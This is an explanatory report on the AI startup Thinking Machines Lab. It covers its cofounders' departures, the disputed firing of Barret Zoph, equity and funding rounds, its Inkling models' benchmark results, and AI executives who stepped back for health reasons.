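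Big companies can also pay out sooner than startups usually do. In January 2026, Kahn and Goldman reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large grants with accelerated vesting, which let some of them turn stock into cash within months.

Dan Walter, an independent pay consultant, told Business Insider that retention at technology startups was the lowest he had ever seen. Some people in his field now want the cliff to come after five years instead of one. That would make leaving expensive, but it would also make the startup's offer look worse to anyone who could be paid by Meta within the year. In March, Thinking Machines Lab advertised for someone to design a new system for granting equity.

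### Selling shares early

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Founders traditionally had to wait until the company was sold or went public. In a secondary sale, a founder sells some of their shares to an investor before then, and the money goes to the founder rather than the company.

In October 2025, the month Tulloch left, Axios suggested that venture capitalists set stricter investment terms to keep founders from leaving. In August 2026, it wrote that investors had done the opposite, giving founders more access to early cash through secondary sales.

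In the example, a founder with $50 million in vested shares might sell a fifth of them for $10 million. The remaining shares could still make the founder much richer, but the founder no longer needs to wait for that payout. A founder who is tired, ill or curious about another lab can afford to leave. Early cash can also help keep a founder, since someone who already has $10 million is under less pressure to accept a rival's offer.

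Axios gives no figures for the rise in secondary sales and doesn't mention any by the cofounders of Thinking Machines Lab. Its explanation of how early cash makes founders more likely to leave is plausible, but it is an opinion about the cause of turnover.

### How good the other explanations are

Axios argued on August 17, 2026, that secondary sales are one reason AI founders leave sooner than earlier technology founders did. It acknowledged that every case is different and offered no data.

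One of its points is that AI founders are often researchers first and entrepreneurs second. That fits Weng, who was publishing long research surveys in the weeks before she resigned, but it fits some of the others less well. Kahn and Goldman noticed that when Metz and Barret Zoph, the company's technology chief, returned to OpenAI in January, they would be working under its head of products rather than its head of research. Kahn and Goldman thought this might mean the two wanted to build products.

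Axios also argues that the labs are building such similar things that it is hard to tell competing from collaborating. A founder who believes this can change employers without feeling that they have abandoned their work. Thinking Machines Lab had set out to be different, but a former OpenAI researcher in contact with its staff told Kahn and Goldman that a "lack of clarity on where the product direction was going" had frustrated some of them. The researcher said the problem had since eased.

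Axios also argues that starting an AI company has become so easy that founders have not suffered enough for theirs to feel bound to it. There is some evidence that starting one has become easy. Thinking Machines Lab raised money before it had a product, and 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues in August 2026 to found a startup. But all four cofounders who left Thinking Machines Lab went to large, established companies instead of starting new ones.

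There is better evidence that researchers are drawn to shares in companies close to a stock-market listing. Axios reported in early August that some researchers want equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before a possible listing, after which they could expect to sell it. Kahn and Goldman had found in January that both companies were talking about listing within a year or two, far sooner than a new lab could. The prospect of a listing could help explain moves to OpenAI, including Weng's, though she has never mentioned it. It can't explain moves to Meta, whose shares have traded publicly since 2012.

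Some researchers also fear that their skills will lose value as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that even clients with a lot of stock often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Most of these explanations lack a named source with firsthand knowledge like hers, but she was talking about technology workers in general, and none of the cofounders has given this as a reason.

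The best-supported explanation is that rivals offered people a lot of money. Business Insider's four sources agree on this, one of the people who left confirmed it in their own case, and a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Kahn and Goldman said the January departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and the researcher was describing other people's motives. The evidence gives fair reason to think that money drew many of the 13 away, but because it covers the founding team as a group, it is a poor basis for deciding why any particular cofounder left.

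### Computing power, and a second round of departures

Large labs can attract top researchers with computing power, influence and research freedom as well as pay. An executive recruiter told Axios that the moves were partly about money and partly about "some ego about changing the world".

Computing power is the easiest of these to check, and even there both big and young labs have advantages. The big labs have spent billions on data centers, and Kahn and Goldman explain that they buy enough chips to be priority customers for Nvidia, the main supplier. But they also have to run their models for huge numbers of customers, which leaves less capacity for experiments. A young lab with few customers can use most of its chips for research, if it can get enough of them. Neither Tulloch nor Weng has said that a shortage of computing power was a reason for leaving.

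The first three cofounders to leave have since left their next employers or announced that they would, which makes it harder to blame the startup alone. In August 2026, Zoph left OpenAI for Google and Metz left it for Meta. On September 9, Tulloch told his colleagues at Meta that he was leaving, 11 months after he had told Thinking Machines Lab the same. According to Albergotti, he had delayed his exit until Meta released its new AI assistant, Muse, which it had announced the day before. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, but when The Next Web covered the move, neither company had confirmed it and nobody had reported his reasons.

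All three had moved to companies with far more money and computing power than Thinking Machines Lab, and all three left those companies within a year. A shortage of either at the startup therefore can't fully explain why they left it. Money could still have played a part in their second departures, since a researcher whose stock vests within months has little unearned pay to lose by leaving. Whether this applied to Tulloch depends on his terms with Meta, which remain private.

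## The dismissal of Barret Zoph and the January 2026 return of staff to OpenAI

Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two more of the cofounders, left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI on January 14, 2026, three months after Tulloch went to Meta. Sam Schoenholz, a researcher on the founding team but not a cofounder, went with them. Murati fired Zoph, the company's chief technology officer, that day. People familiar with her explanation to staff said she accused him of misconduct. He disputes the company's account.

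Money may have mattered here too. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that some of those leaving had "insane packages" waiting for them at OpenAI. But Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had also reportedly quarreled with Murati about how to run the company. Nobody has reported a similar quarrel involving Tulloch or Weng.

### From Monday's meeting to Wednesday's announcements

On Monday, January 12, Schoenholz asked Murati to meet with him, Zoph and Metz, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*. All four had worked together at OpenAI.

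The Wall Street Journal described what was probably the same meeting. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting, calls it contentious. Zoph and two others argued that he should have more power to make decisions. Murati asked why Zoph had not been doing his job in recent months.

Zoph also told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, according to a memo to OpenAI's staff by Fidji Simo, its CEO of Applications. In Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, the technology writer Alex Heath reports having seen the memo. Whether Zoph said it in the meeting or separately is unclear.

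On Wednesday, Murati told a company-wide meeting that she had fired Zoph. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz each posted in the company's Slack that they were quitting, one person familiar with the matter told The Information. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reported that their resignations surprised Murati.

Murati announced Zoph's exit on X at 4:13 p.m. and named Soumith Chintala as the new technology chief in the same post. Contrary Research puts Simo's post welcoming Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz to OpenAI at 5:11 p.m. These are almost certainly San Francisco times, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) appeared at 5:32 p.m. there. Zoph was to report to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph.

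Simo wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks". The New York Times reported that Zoph had been talking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about returning since October. If either account is right, Zoph was well past "considering" when he spoke to Murati on Monday. The Slack resignations also look less like a spontaneous protest. Metz and Schoenholz had probably already decided to leave, although the firing may have determined the day they resigned.

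Chintala had joined the company only in November, from FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. Murati may already have been planning to replace Zoph when the Monday meeting took place, or she may have needed someone quickly and picked the most obvious person.

### The accusations against Zoph

Murati gave no reason for the firing in her public post. Public accounts of her reasons come from unnamed sources and from reports of what she told staff, and they differ.

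The phrase "unethical conduct" first appeared in Core Memory, a technology publication, whose reporter Kylie Robison cited two sources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines*. A person with knowledge of the situation told The Information that Murati had given staff "unethical conduct" as the reason for dismissing Zoph. The person who described Wednesday's meeting to the same publication said the reasons were poor performance and speaking with competitors. The Journal reported that Murati's internal statement mentioned problems with performance and conduct. A source told Wired that Zoph had passed confidential company information to competitors.

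| Accusation | Where it comes from | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Unethical conduct" | Unnamed sources of Core Memory and The Information | Zoph says the company never gave him this reason. Simo wrote that OpenAI did not share the concern. |
| Poor performance | One unnamed source of The Information; the Journal's report of Murati's internal statement | Zoph says the company never gave him this reason. |
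| Speaking with competitors | One unnamed source of The Information | Simo wrote that OpenAI had been arranging the hire for weeks. |
| Sharing confidential information with competitors | One unnamed source of Wired | Zoph and Simo replied to the broader claim of unethical conduct. |

The last two accusations differ greatly in seriousness. Talking to a competitor about a job is ordinary, although a company can fairly object when its technology chief does it for months. Giving a competitor confidential information could break Zoph's contract and possibly the law. The evidence that he talked to OpenAI is decent, because an OpenAI executive wrote that he did. The allegation that he leaked confidential information comes from one anonymous source, and the accounts of Wired's report in The Decoder and Sources identify neither the information nor who received it. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI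 "would be the obvious candidate", but that is a guess based on where Zoph went next.

The more serious claim may have grown out of the milder one as people repeated it, or Murati may have known of something specific and chosen not to describe it to a hundred employees.

### What Zoph and OpenAI answered

Zoph did not answer Kahn and Goldman on the record that week, but he later gave the Journal a statement. He said the company had fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company" and had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as a reason. He called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory".

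Zoph's denial, as The Independent quotes it, concerns what the company told him. Murati could have fired him without giving a reason and then given one to the staff, so his statement and the reports of hers could both be accurate. But his calling the suggestion defamatory shows that he rejects the accusation, or at least wants people to stop repeating it.

Simo addressed the alleged "unethical reasons" for the firing in her memo, writing, "We do not share these concerns." OpenAI knew Zoph well, since he had been a vice president there until 2024. But it was also hiring him, so it had a reason to take his side. Simo does not mention any investigation in the passages that reporters have quoted.

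The Journal's sources said that Murati had worried about Zoph's productivity in the months before she fired him. They also said that she learned in the summer of 2025 that he was in a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. He denied it at first, but both later confirmed it. The colleague has since left the company. Zoph took a break from work and returned that July to a technical role with fewer responsibilities, though he was still technology chief when Murati fired him.

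Zoph told the Journal that managers often go back to individual technical work. He said he had done so for two months and contributed to several projects, and that he had taken time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family. Whether he neglected his job depends partly on how much of the "recent months" that absence covered.

Murati had known about the relationship for about half a year when Zoph was fired, although The Independent's headline makes it look like the immediate cause. The reporting does not make clear whether the "conduct" in her internal statement refers to the relationship, his contact with competitors or something else.

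Zoph and Simo agree that he told Murati he might leave before she fired him. His plan to leave therefore probably determined the timing, even if Murati had other complaints. An employer may act on a long-standing grievance because an executive is going anyway, or may have no such grievance and fire the executive to protect confidential work or control the announcement. No public finding has resolved the matter. Five months later, WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) still described the claims as allegations.

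### The disagreement over the company's direction

The dispute about Zoph stemmed from a disagreement about whether the company could succeed on its own. The New York Times reported that he, Metz and Schoenholz had become deeply unhappy with the company's direction. It trailed OpenAI and other competitors in releasing products and was struggling to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. The three had urged Murati to make a deal with a bigger company. Meta had discussed buying Thinking Machines, and Murati had grown closer to Anthropic's chief executive, but no deal followed.

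People close to the company made similar complaints to Heath, telling him that it lacked a clear product or business strategy and had been having trouble with the new funding round for a couple of months. He also wrote that it had not been training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products can build on. Its only product, Tinker, relied on models that others had made. That could have frustrated researchers who had come from OpenAI, where new models appeared every few months, whatever they thought of Murati.

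Meta's spokesman had denied any interest in buying the company, but Heath also reported that Zuckerberg had approached Murati about it. Heath's sources said the talks did not get far.

Murati reportedly had a majority vote on the board, which may explain the request for more decision-making power. Cofounders who wanted a sale would have been unable to outvote her. They could persuade her or ask her to give up some of her authority, and leave if she refused. This is an inference, as accounts of the meeting do not mention the voting arrangement.

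Murati's side of this argument is mostly missing. The confusion over products had reportedly eased by then, and the company released its own model six months later. Murati had just raised $2 billion to build an independent lab and could reasonably have thought it too early to sell. Her critics were talking to OpenAI while they urged her to find a buyer, so some of them may have been more interested in leaving the company than in fixing it.

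### How each side spoke in public

Murati wrote publicly, "We have parted ways with Barret Zoph," and praised Chintala as "a brilliant and seasoned leader". She did not thank Zoph or wish him well, and Dataconomy noted that she mentioned no other departures. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* reported that the company made no other public comment at the time.

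When Weng left in July, Murati wrote that the company would miss her and that she was glad Weng was putting her health first. Weng had been the first to explain her decision publicly, whereas Zoph's explanation reached the public through a newspaper after the accusations had spread.

OpenAI also handled the two hires differently. Simo announced Zoph's return on X within the hour and wrote that OpenAI was "thrilled". OpenAI confirmed Weng's hire when reporters asked, two days after her resignation.

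In the public record, Murati seems cold toward Zoph but does not accuse him of anything. The accusations came from internal statements and unnamed sources. She may have wanted them to stay inside the company, or expected anything she told about 100 people to reach the press.

### The departures that followed

By Thursday, January 15, reporters had learned that at least two more researchers were leaving: Lia Guy, who was going to OpenAI, and Ian O'Connell. That brought the total to five departures in two days, at least four of them to OpenAI.

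The New York Times counted about nine others, out of roughly 100 employees, who had gone to OpenAI or had offers from it. Heath compared the week to November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman and nearly all the staff threatened to quit. But only about a dozen people at Thinking Machines had left for OpenAI or could have, and most of the staff stayed.

By mid-May, Business Insider counted only five founding-team members who had gone to OpenAI, including Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. Some of those with offers must therefore have turned them down or been later hires outside the founding team. The Next Web (2026) reported that Devendra Chaplot left for xAI in March, and he is probably the one founding-team member Business Insider counted as going there.

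The loss was more serious among the cofounders, of whom only Murati, Schulman and Weng remained. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that several of the company's investors told her the announcement had completely surprised them.

The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman guessed that Simo had seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising by hiring its best-known people. Investors dislike seeing founders leave, and the funding talks failed that month. But people at Thinking Machines said the round had been in trouble for some time before the departures, and OpenAI had good reason to want experienced researchers it already knew.

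### Where Zoph and Metz went next

Neither cofounder stayed at OpenAI for long. Soon after Zoph arrived, OpenAI put him in charge of selling its AI to businesses, according to The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. The job mattered because OpenAI had decided to focus on its main sources of revenue ahead of a planned stock-market listing. WinBuzzer reported that the role involved contracts, pricing and customer support.

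That was far from research, and it was not quite the product-building job Kahn and Goldman had thought he might want. Zoph left on June 19. OpenAI confirmed his exit to The Verge but gave no public reason. He was one of several well-known researchers to change jobs in a short period. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) also covered Noam Shazeer's move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI and John Jumper's from Google DeepMind to Anthropic.

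On August 26, Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as vice president of research (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*). He had left OpenAI two months earlier. He had previously spent six years at Google Brain, a research group that Google merged into DeepMind in 2023, so this was his second return to a former employer in 2026. He joined during a reorganization in which Google was moving some teams out of DeepMind.

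Two of the world's largest AI labs have given Zoph senior jobs since the accusations appeared. Their executives evidently did not think these disqualified him, though they may have known no more than the public does about what happened in January.

Fried reported that Metz, who started at Meta in the last week of August, was to work under Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI efforts. Metz had returned to OpenAI to work for Zoph, who was gone by late June. People often look for another job when their manager leaves, but it is unknown whether Metz did so for that reason.

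## The company's products, staff and money before and after she left

When Weng left Thinking Machines Lab at the end of July 2026, the company had one established product and a two-week-old AI model, and only two of its six cofounders remained. It has since released three more models and reportedly asked investors for $5 billion. Its record since January 2026 is a fair test of whether losing so many founders would cripple it, as some observers feared after that month's departures.

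### What the company was selling

Tinker, the fine-tuning service, came out in October 2025. Customers can train a model on labeled examples or by reinforcement learning, while the company runs the computers. According to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, using Tinker still takes a good deal of machine-learning expertise. Early users of the service included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley.

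Businesses pay for it too. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, citing The Information, reported in September 2026 that the company had at least a few hundred million dollars in annualized revenue. Annualized revenue is the revenue from a short recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year, so it can be well above what the company has collected. It is still a lot for a company whose first product was 11 months old.

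The company had also previewed what it calls interaction models, which take in live audio, video and text. They are the closest it has come to the AI it promised at launch, which would work alongside people, but as a research preview they probably earned little.

Tinker's customers could fine-tune one of the company's own models for the first time when it released Inkling on July 15. Anyone can download Inkling for free, so the company has to make its money from customers who want help adapting it.

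To advertise that help, the company had Inkling fine-tune itself to avoid the letter "e" entirely, which prompting alone could not reliably achieve. Inkling wrote the training data and the test, ran the job through Tinker and loaded the new weights. Weng had published her essay on self-improving AI 11 days earlier, so the demonstration lends a little support to Latent Space's guess that the essay hinted at the company's thinking. But people chose the goal, and the training changed one of the model's habits without making it more capable.

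### How Inkling compared with its rivals

Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text or other input to a few of them. As a result, only about 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters are active at a time, so it takes much less computing power to run than its full size suggests, as SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) explains.

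The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the company's model in the same size class as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models, but found several design details he had seen less often elsewhere. These details suggest the company's researchers were trying out their own ideas.

The best independent results come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Inkling scored 41 on launch day, according to the firm's *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the previous leader among American open-weight models, had 38. Google's Gemma 4 31B had 29 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 24.

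"American" matters here because the strongest open-weight models come from China. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledged in its launch post, *Inkling* (2026), that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommended it as a base for customization.

Inkling scored 1238 points on a test of real office tasks, ahead of Kimi K2.6, a newer Chinese model, which scored 1190. It also averaged 25,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce) per task in the index, compared with 43,000 for GLM-5.2, and using fewer tokens usually costs less.

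Its weak point was factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that it answered 40% of a set of hard factual questions correctly. On 63% of the rest, or about 38% of all the questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

Inkling scored 1257 for web apps on Design Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare models' work without knowing which model made it. It tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and came just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 1260. The company chose to publish this result, and web apps may be one of Inkling's strengths.

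These are good results for a first model from a company less than two years old. Weng called Inkling a milestone in her resignation message, and the tests support that, at least for American open-weight models.

### Who stayed and who arrived

Murati and Schulman are the only cofounders still at the company. By mid-May, 13 of the 42 people on the founding team had left. Weng's exit brought the number to at least 14, or a third of the team.

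In November, Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, an article on the Russian business site rb.ru, gave the same fraction, reporting that a third of the team had left. The figure fits the founding team and almost certainly refers to it, not to the company's whole staff.

The company was growing quickly. It had 29 announced employees at its launch in February 2025, roughly 50 that summer and about 100 in January 2026. After hiring from Meta and elsewhere, it had about 140, according to press reports in spring 2026.

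If 29 of those 140 belonged to the founding team, the other 111 or so, nearly four in five, came later. By August 2026, someone who had joined in early 2025 to work with Murati, Zoph, Tulloch, Metz and Weng would have been working with only one of those five.

Headcount is a poor measure of what the company lost. A few senior researchers usually decide how a lab trains its models, and others join partly to work with them, so hiring two engineers does not make up for losing one such researcher. The headcount does show that people kept joining after the January departures, including some who could presumably have found work at richer companies.

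No further leadership changes appear to have become public between August and early December 2026. Murati is still chief executive, and there have been no reports of Schulman or Chintala, the technology chief, leaving.

### Computing power from Google and Nvidia

In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership. The lab will deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems to train its models and run its products, and aims to start deployment in early 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026).

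A gigawatt is roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor, and AI companies use the unit to describe the size of their data centers. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reported that only the largest AI labs had approached that level. Axios took the deal as a sign that Murati meant to compete with those labs directly, not only sell tools for other companies' models.

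None of this capacity was due to arrive until months after Weng left. In the meantime the company has had to get computing power from other sources, including Google, through a cloud agreement. Google also competes with the company in building models and in hiring, and Zoph went to work there in August.

The commitment is very large for a company with a few hundred million dollars in annualized revenue, because a gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars to build. The company will presumably spread the expense over many years or rent the buildings and machines, but either way it needs to keep raising money.

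Nvidia invested in the company as part of the deal. The announcement calls the investment "significant" but gives no amount and no valuation.

### The seed round and the talks at $50 billion

The company raised its first outside money, about $2 billion, in a seed round in the summer of 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the other investors included Accel and Conviction Partners.

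Reports of the company's valuation differ because some give its value before the $2 billion investment and others give its value afterwards. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) puts it at $10 billion before the investment, and Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (2025) puts it at $12 billion afterwards.

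Bloomberg and PYMNTS both give $10 billion as the company's value before the $2 billion investment, so the new investors together would have received 2/12 of the company, or 16.7%. A pre-money figure of $8 billion has also circulated, which would result from treating $10 billion as the post-money value and subtracting the $2 billion. The mistake is easy to make because many reports leave out which value they mean. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, for example, mentions only "a ten-billion-dollar valuation".

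By November 2025, the company was in early talks to raise up to $5 billion more at a valuation of about $50 billion. Reuters reported that some of Bloomberg's sources thought the valuation might reach $55 billion or $60 billion. The round would have more than quadrupled the company's value in about four months. During that time, it had launched Tinker but no model of its own.

The talks, which were in trouble before Zoph and Metz left, ended without a deal in January 2026. The company continued to operate on what remained of the $2 billion, revenue from Tinker and, from March, Nvidia's investment.

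### The $5 billion round

On September 3, 2026, 38 days after Weng announced her resignation, news broke that Thinking Machines Lab was trying again to raise money. The first version of the story, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, reported that the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, and that Accel was in talks to lead the round.

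The Information then reported a higher amount, between $5 billion and $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. Writing for The Next Web, Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that many outlets had already copied the first figure and did not correct it. Dina also traced the new details to Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the plan to investors in its own funds.

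A venture firm that owns part of a company has good information about it, but also has a reason to want others to hear a high price, which makes its earlier investment look successful. The report was therefore probably accurate about the terms under discussion, but it was not evidence that anyone had agreed to them.

On November 5 the company reportedly began raising $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, which the Chinese site marks as machine-written, describes this as an announcement by the company. Стаценко wrote more cautiously a day later that the company was preparing to raise the money. The amount and valuation match those in the September talks, so this is almost certainly the same round.

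There appears to be no report that the funding round had closed by early December 2026. The $40 billion figure is therefore the valuation the company is seeking, and its last known valuation from a completed round is $12 billion.

On those terms, the new investors would put in $5 billion at a pre-money value of $40 billion. The company would then be worth $45 billion, and they would own 11.1% of it.

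| When | Amount | Pre-money value | New investors' share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | About $2 billion | $10 billion | 16.7% | Completed |
| November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | About $50 billion, if the reported figure was pre-money | Up to 9.1% | Talks failed in January 2026 |
| March 2026 | Undisclosed, from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Completed |
| September 2026 | $5 billion to $6 billion | At least $40 billion | Up to 13.0% | Apparently led to the November round |
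| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion | 11.1% | No report of a close by early December |

PYMNTS calls the new price a fourfold increase, comparing the pre-money values of the two rounds. The increase is smaller for someone who already owned shares after the seed round, when the company was worth $12 billion. It would be worth $40 billion before the new round, or 3.3 times as much. The gain per share is smaller still, because Nvidia's investment and grants to employees have added shares since the seed round.

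In the earlier example, a founder with a 1% grant who left after 20 months gave up shares worth about $70 million. At a $40 billion valuation, those shares would be worth up to $233 million. Weng's stake and terms are private, and it isn't known whether she expected such a price in July. If she did, she had a strong financial reason to stay, so she is less likely to have left for money unless OpenAI offered her a lot.

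Nvidia's role makes the valuation harder to interpret. Nvidia would invest between $2.5 billion and $3 billion, and Thinking Machines has committed to using at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. Some of the investment would probably pay for those systems. An investor that expects to sell a company billions of dollars' worth of equipment can afford to pay more for its shares than one that hopes to profit from the shares alone.

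### The models released since July

The company released Inkling-Small on July 30, two days after Weng's last day. It was the first release since her resignation. The model has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes its performance as comparable to Inkling's at about a quarter of the size. The company had already previewed it with Inkling, so the work dates from Weng's time there.

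Artificial Analysis (2026) found that no open-weight model of the same size or smaller scored higher than Inkling-Small. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a slightly larger Chinese model, had the same score. Inkling-Small answered 31% of the factual questions correctly, fewer than Inkling did.

Inkling 2 Small followed on November 5, the day of the funding news. It has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. It scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, which looks like a step back from Inkling's 41 in July.

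The later model was a big improvement on the first. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index with harder ones, and scores fell for all models. Its page on the first model, *Inkling*, now lists a score of 12, which is the fair comparison for the later model's 31.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Total and active parameters | Score on the revised index | Cost per test task |
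|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 15 | 975 billion, 41 billion | 12 | $1.35 |
| Inkling-Small | July 30 | 276 billion, 12 billion | 13 | $0.20 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 594 billion, 17 billion | 31 | $1.18 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 20 | 26 billion, 5.4 billion | 20 | $0.59 |

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) found the biggest gains in work that takes many steps. Inkling 2 Small scored 46% on a test of automating office software, up from 5% for Inkling-Small. On a coding test that measures whether a program's maintainers would accept the model's changes, the score rose from 5% to 25%.

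The model also made up fewer facts, mainly because it declined to answer more often. It attempted 53% of the factual questions and got 34% right, while Inkling-Small attempted 77% and got 32% right. Declining to answer when unsure is useful, but the model had learned few new facts.

Customers may care more about the price than the score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored 31 at one of its settings, but it cost $7.77 per task, more than six times as much.

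The company's models are still well behind the leading ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the revised index in late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and newer models have since scored higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release, scored 46. Inkling 2 Small would be the strongest open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. Inkling had earlier been the strongest open-weight model from the United States.

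The company at first offered Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside experts had tested the model's safety and tried to make it misbehave. Testing first makes sense because a company can't take a model back once people have downloaded it. Weng had run this kind of testing at OpenAI. The testing at Thinking Machines Lab went ahead without her, and it is unknown whether she had any part in the company's policy.

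Inkling 2 Mini, released on November 20, is small enough to run on a laptop. It sends each token through half of its layers three times, which lets it do more computation with fewer parameters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), it matched Qwen3.8 27B, a Chinese model, at about a sixth of the cost per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did better than both, scoring 28 at $0.15 per task, but customers can't run it on their own machines.

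### Whether losing its founders crippled the company

The most pessimistic predictions about Thinking Machines Lab have been wrong so far. The company has released four models in just over four months, grew by about 40 people in the months after Zoph and Metz left, and is reportedly raising money at more than three times its last known valuation.

Smaller damage from the departures is harder to rule out. The company sought a valuation of about $50 billion in late 2025 and is seeking $40 billion a year later. It now has its own models, a deal for a gigawatt of computing power and substantial revenue, all of which should have raised its valuation. Investors may value it less because it lost four cofounders. But no investor is known to have agreed to the $50 billion valuation, so that figure may have been too optimistic from the start.

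Accel and Nvidia both owned shares before September, and existing investors often support a company partly to protect their earlier investment. A large investment from a new investor would therefore be better evidence that outsiders aren't worried about the departures.

The new models are a better test of how the January departures affected the company than of how Weng's did. Inkling 2 Small came out almost ten months after Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left, long enough for their absence to have hurt it, but only 100 days after Weng's last day. DoNews reports that one stage of its training, a joint reinforcement learning run, took nine days. The research and earlier stages must have taken much longer, and some of that work was probably under way while she was still there.

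Even a year from now, it will be difficult to say how much Weng's departure harmed the company. Her duties were never public, so outsiders can't attribute a late product or a weak result to her absence. If she mainly recruited people and helped keep the team together, the damage would show up as further resignations. No senior resignations have become public since August.

The $5 billion matters more to the company's immediate future. The company got through the failure of its last funding round, but it had not then committed to a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. The first of those systems are due in early 2027, so a second failed round would be much harder to get through.

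## Other AI leaders who stepped back over health, and the evidence on overwork

Weng resigned 18 days after Fidji Simo gave up her full-time job at OpenAI because of a chronic illness. News reports grouped the two with earlier health departures at OpenAI, xAI and C3.ai, and Business Insider argued that the AI race was damaging people's health. But Weng blamed stress and workload without naming a diagnosis. The other four people in these reports each named an illness, and only two of them connected it with how they had worked.

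### Four illnesses

Simo was ill long before OpenAI hired her in May 2025. She learned in 2019 that she had postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, or POTS, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI二号人物、产品负责人宣布因病卸任 转做兼职顾问* (2026). In people with POTS, the heart races when they stand up, which can cause palpitations, dizziness and fainting.

In April 2026, three months after she brought Zoph back to OpenAI, Simo had a relapse and took medical leave, which she expected to last "several weeks". She told staff in a memo that she had postponed medical tests and new therapies throughout her time at the company to avoid missing a day of work. "It's now clear that I've pushed a little too far," she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*.

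Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* that Simo's condition got worse during her leave. On July 9 Simo announced that she would become a part-time adviser because recovery would take much longer than she had hoped.

She also wrote on X that people had called it brave of her to put her health first, but that she had many times failed to do so. Two years after she fell ill, Facebook, where she was an executive, offered her a year of sick leave, and she refused without stopping to think. Mark Zuckerberg told her to take the long view, and 凤凰网科技 reports that she now wishes she had listened. Simo does blame work in a sense, but she mostly blames her own habit of putting it before treatment, which goes back at least two employers.

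Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, stepped down when Simo went on leave. Rouch wrote on LinkedIn that she wanted to focus on recovering from cancer and hoped to return in a different role if her health allowed. She had taken leave once before. Axios reported no sign that she blamed the job.

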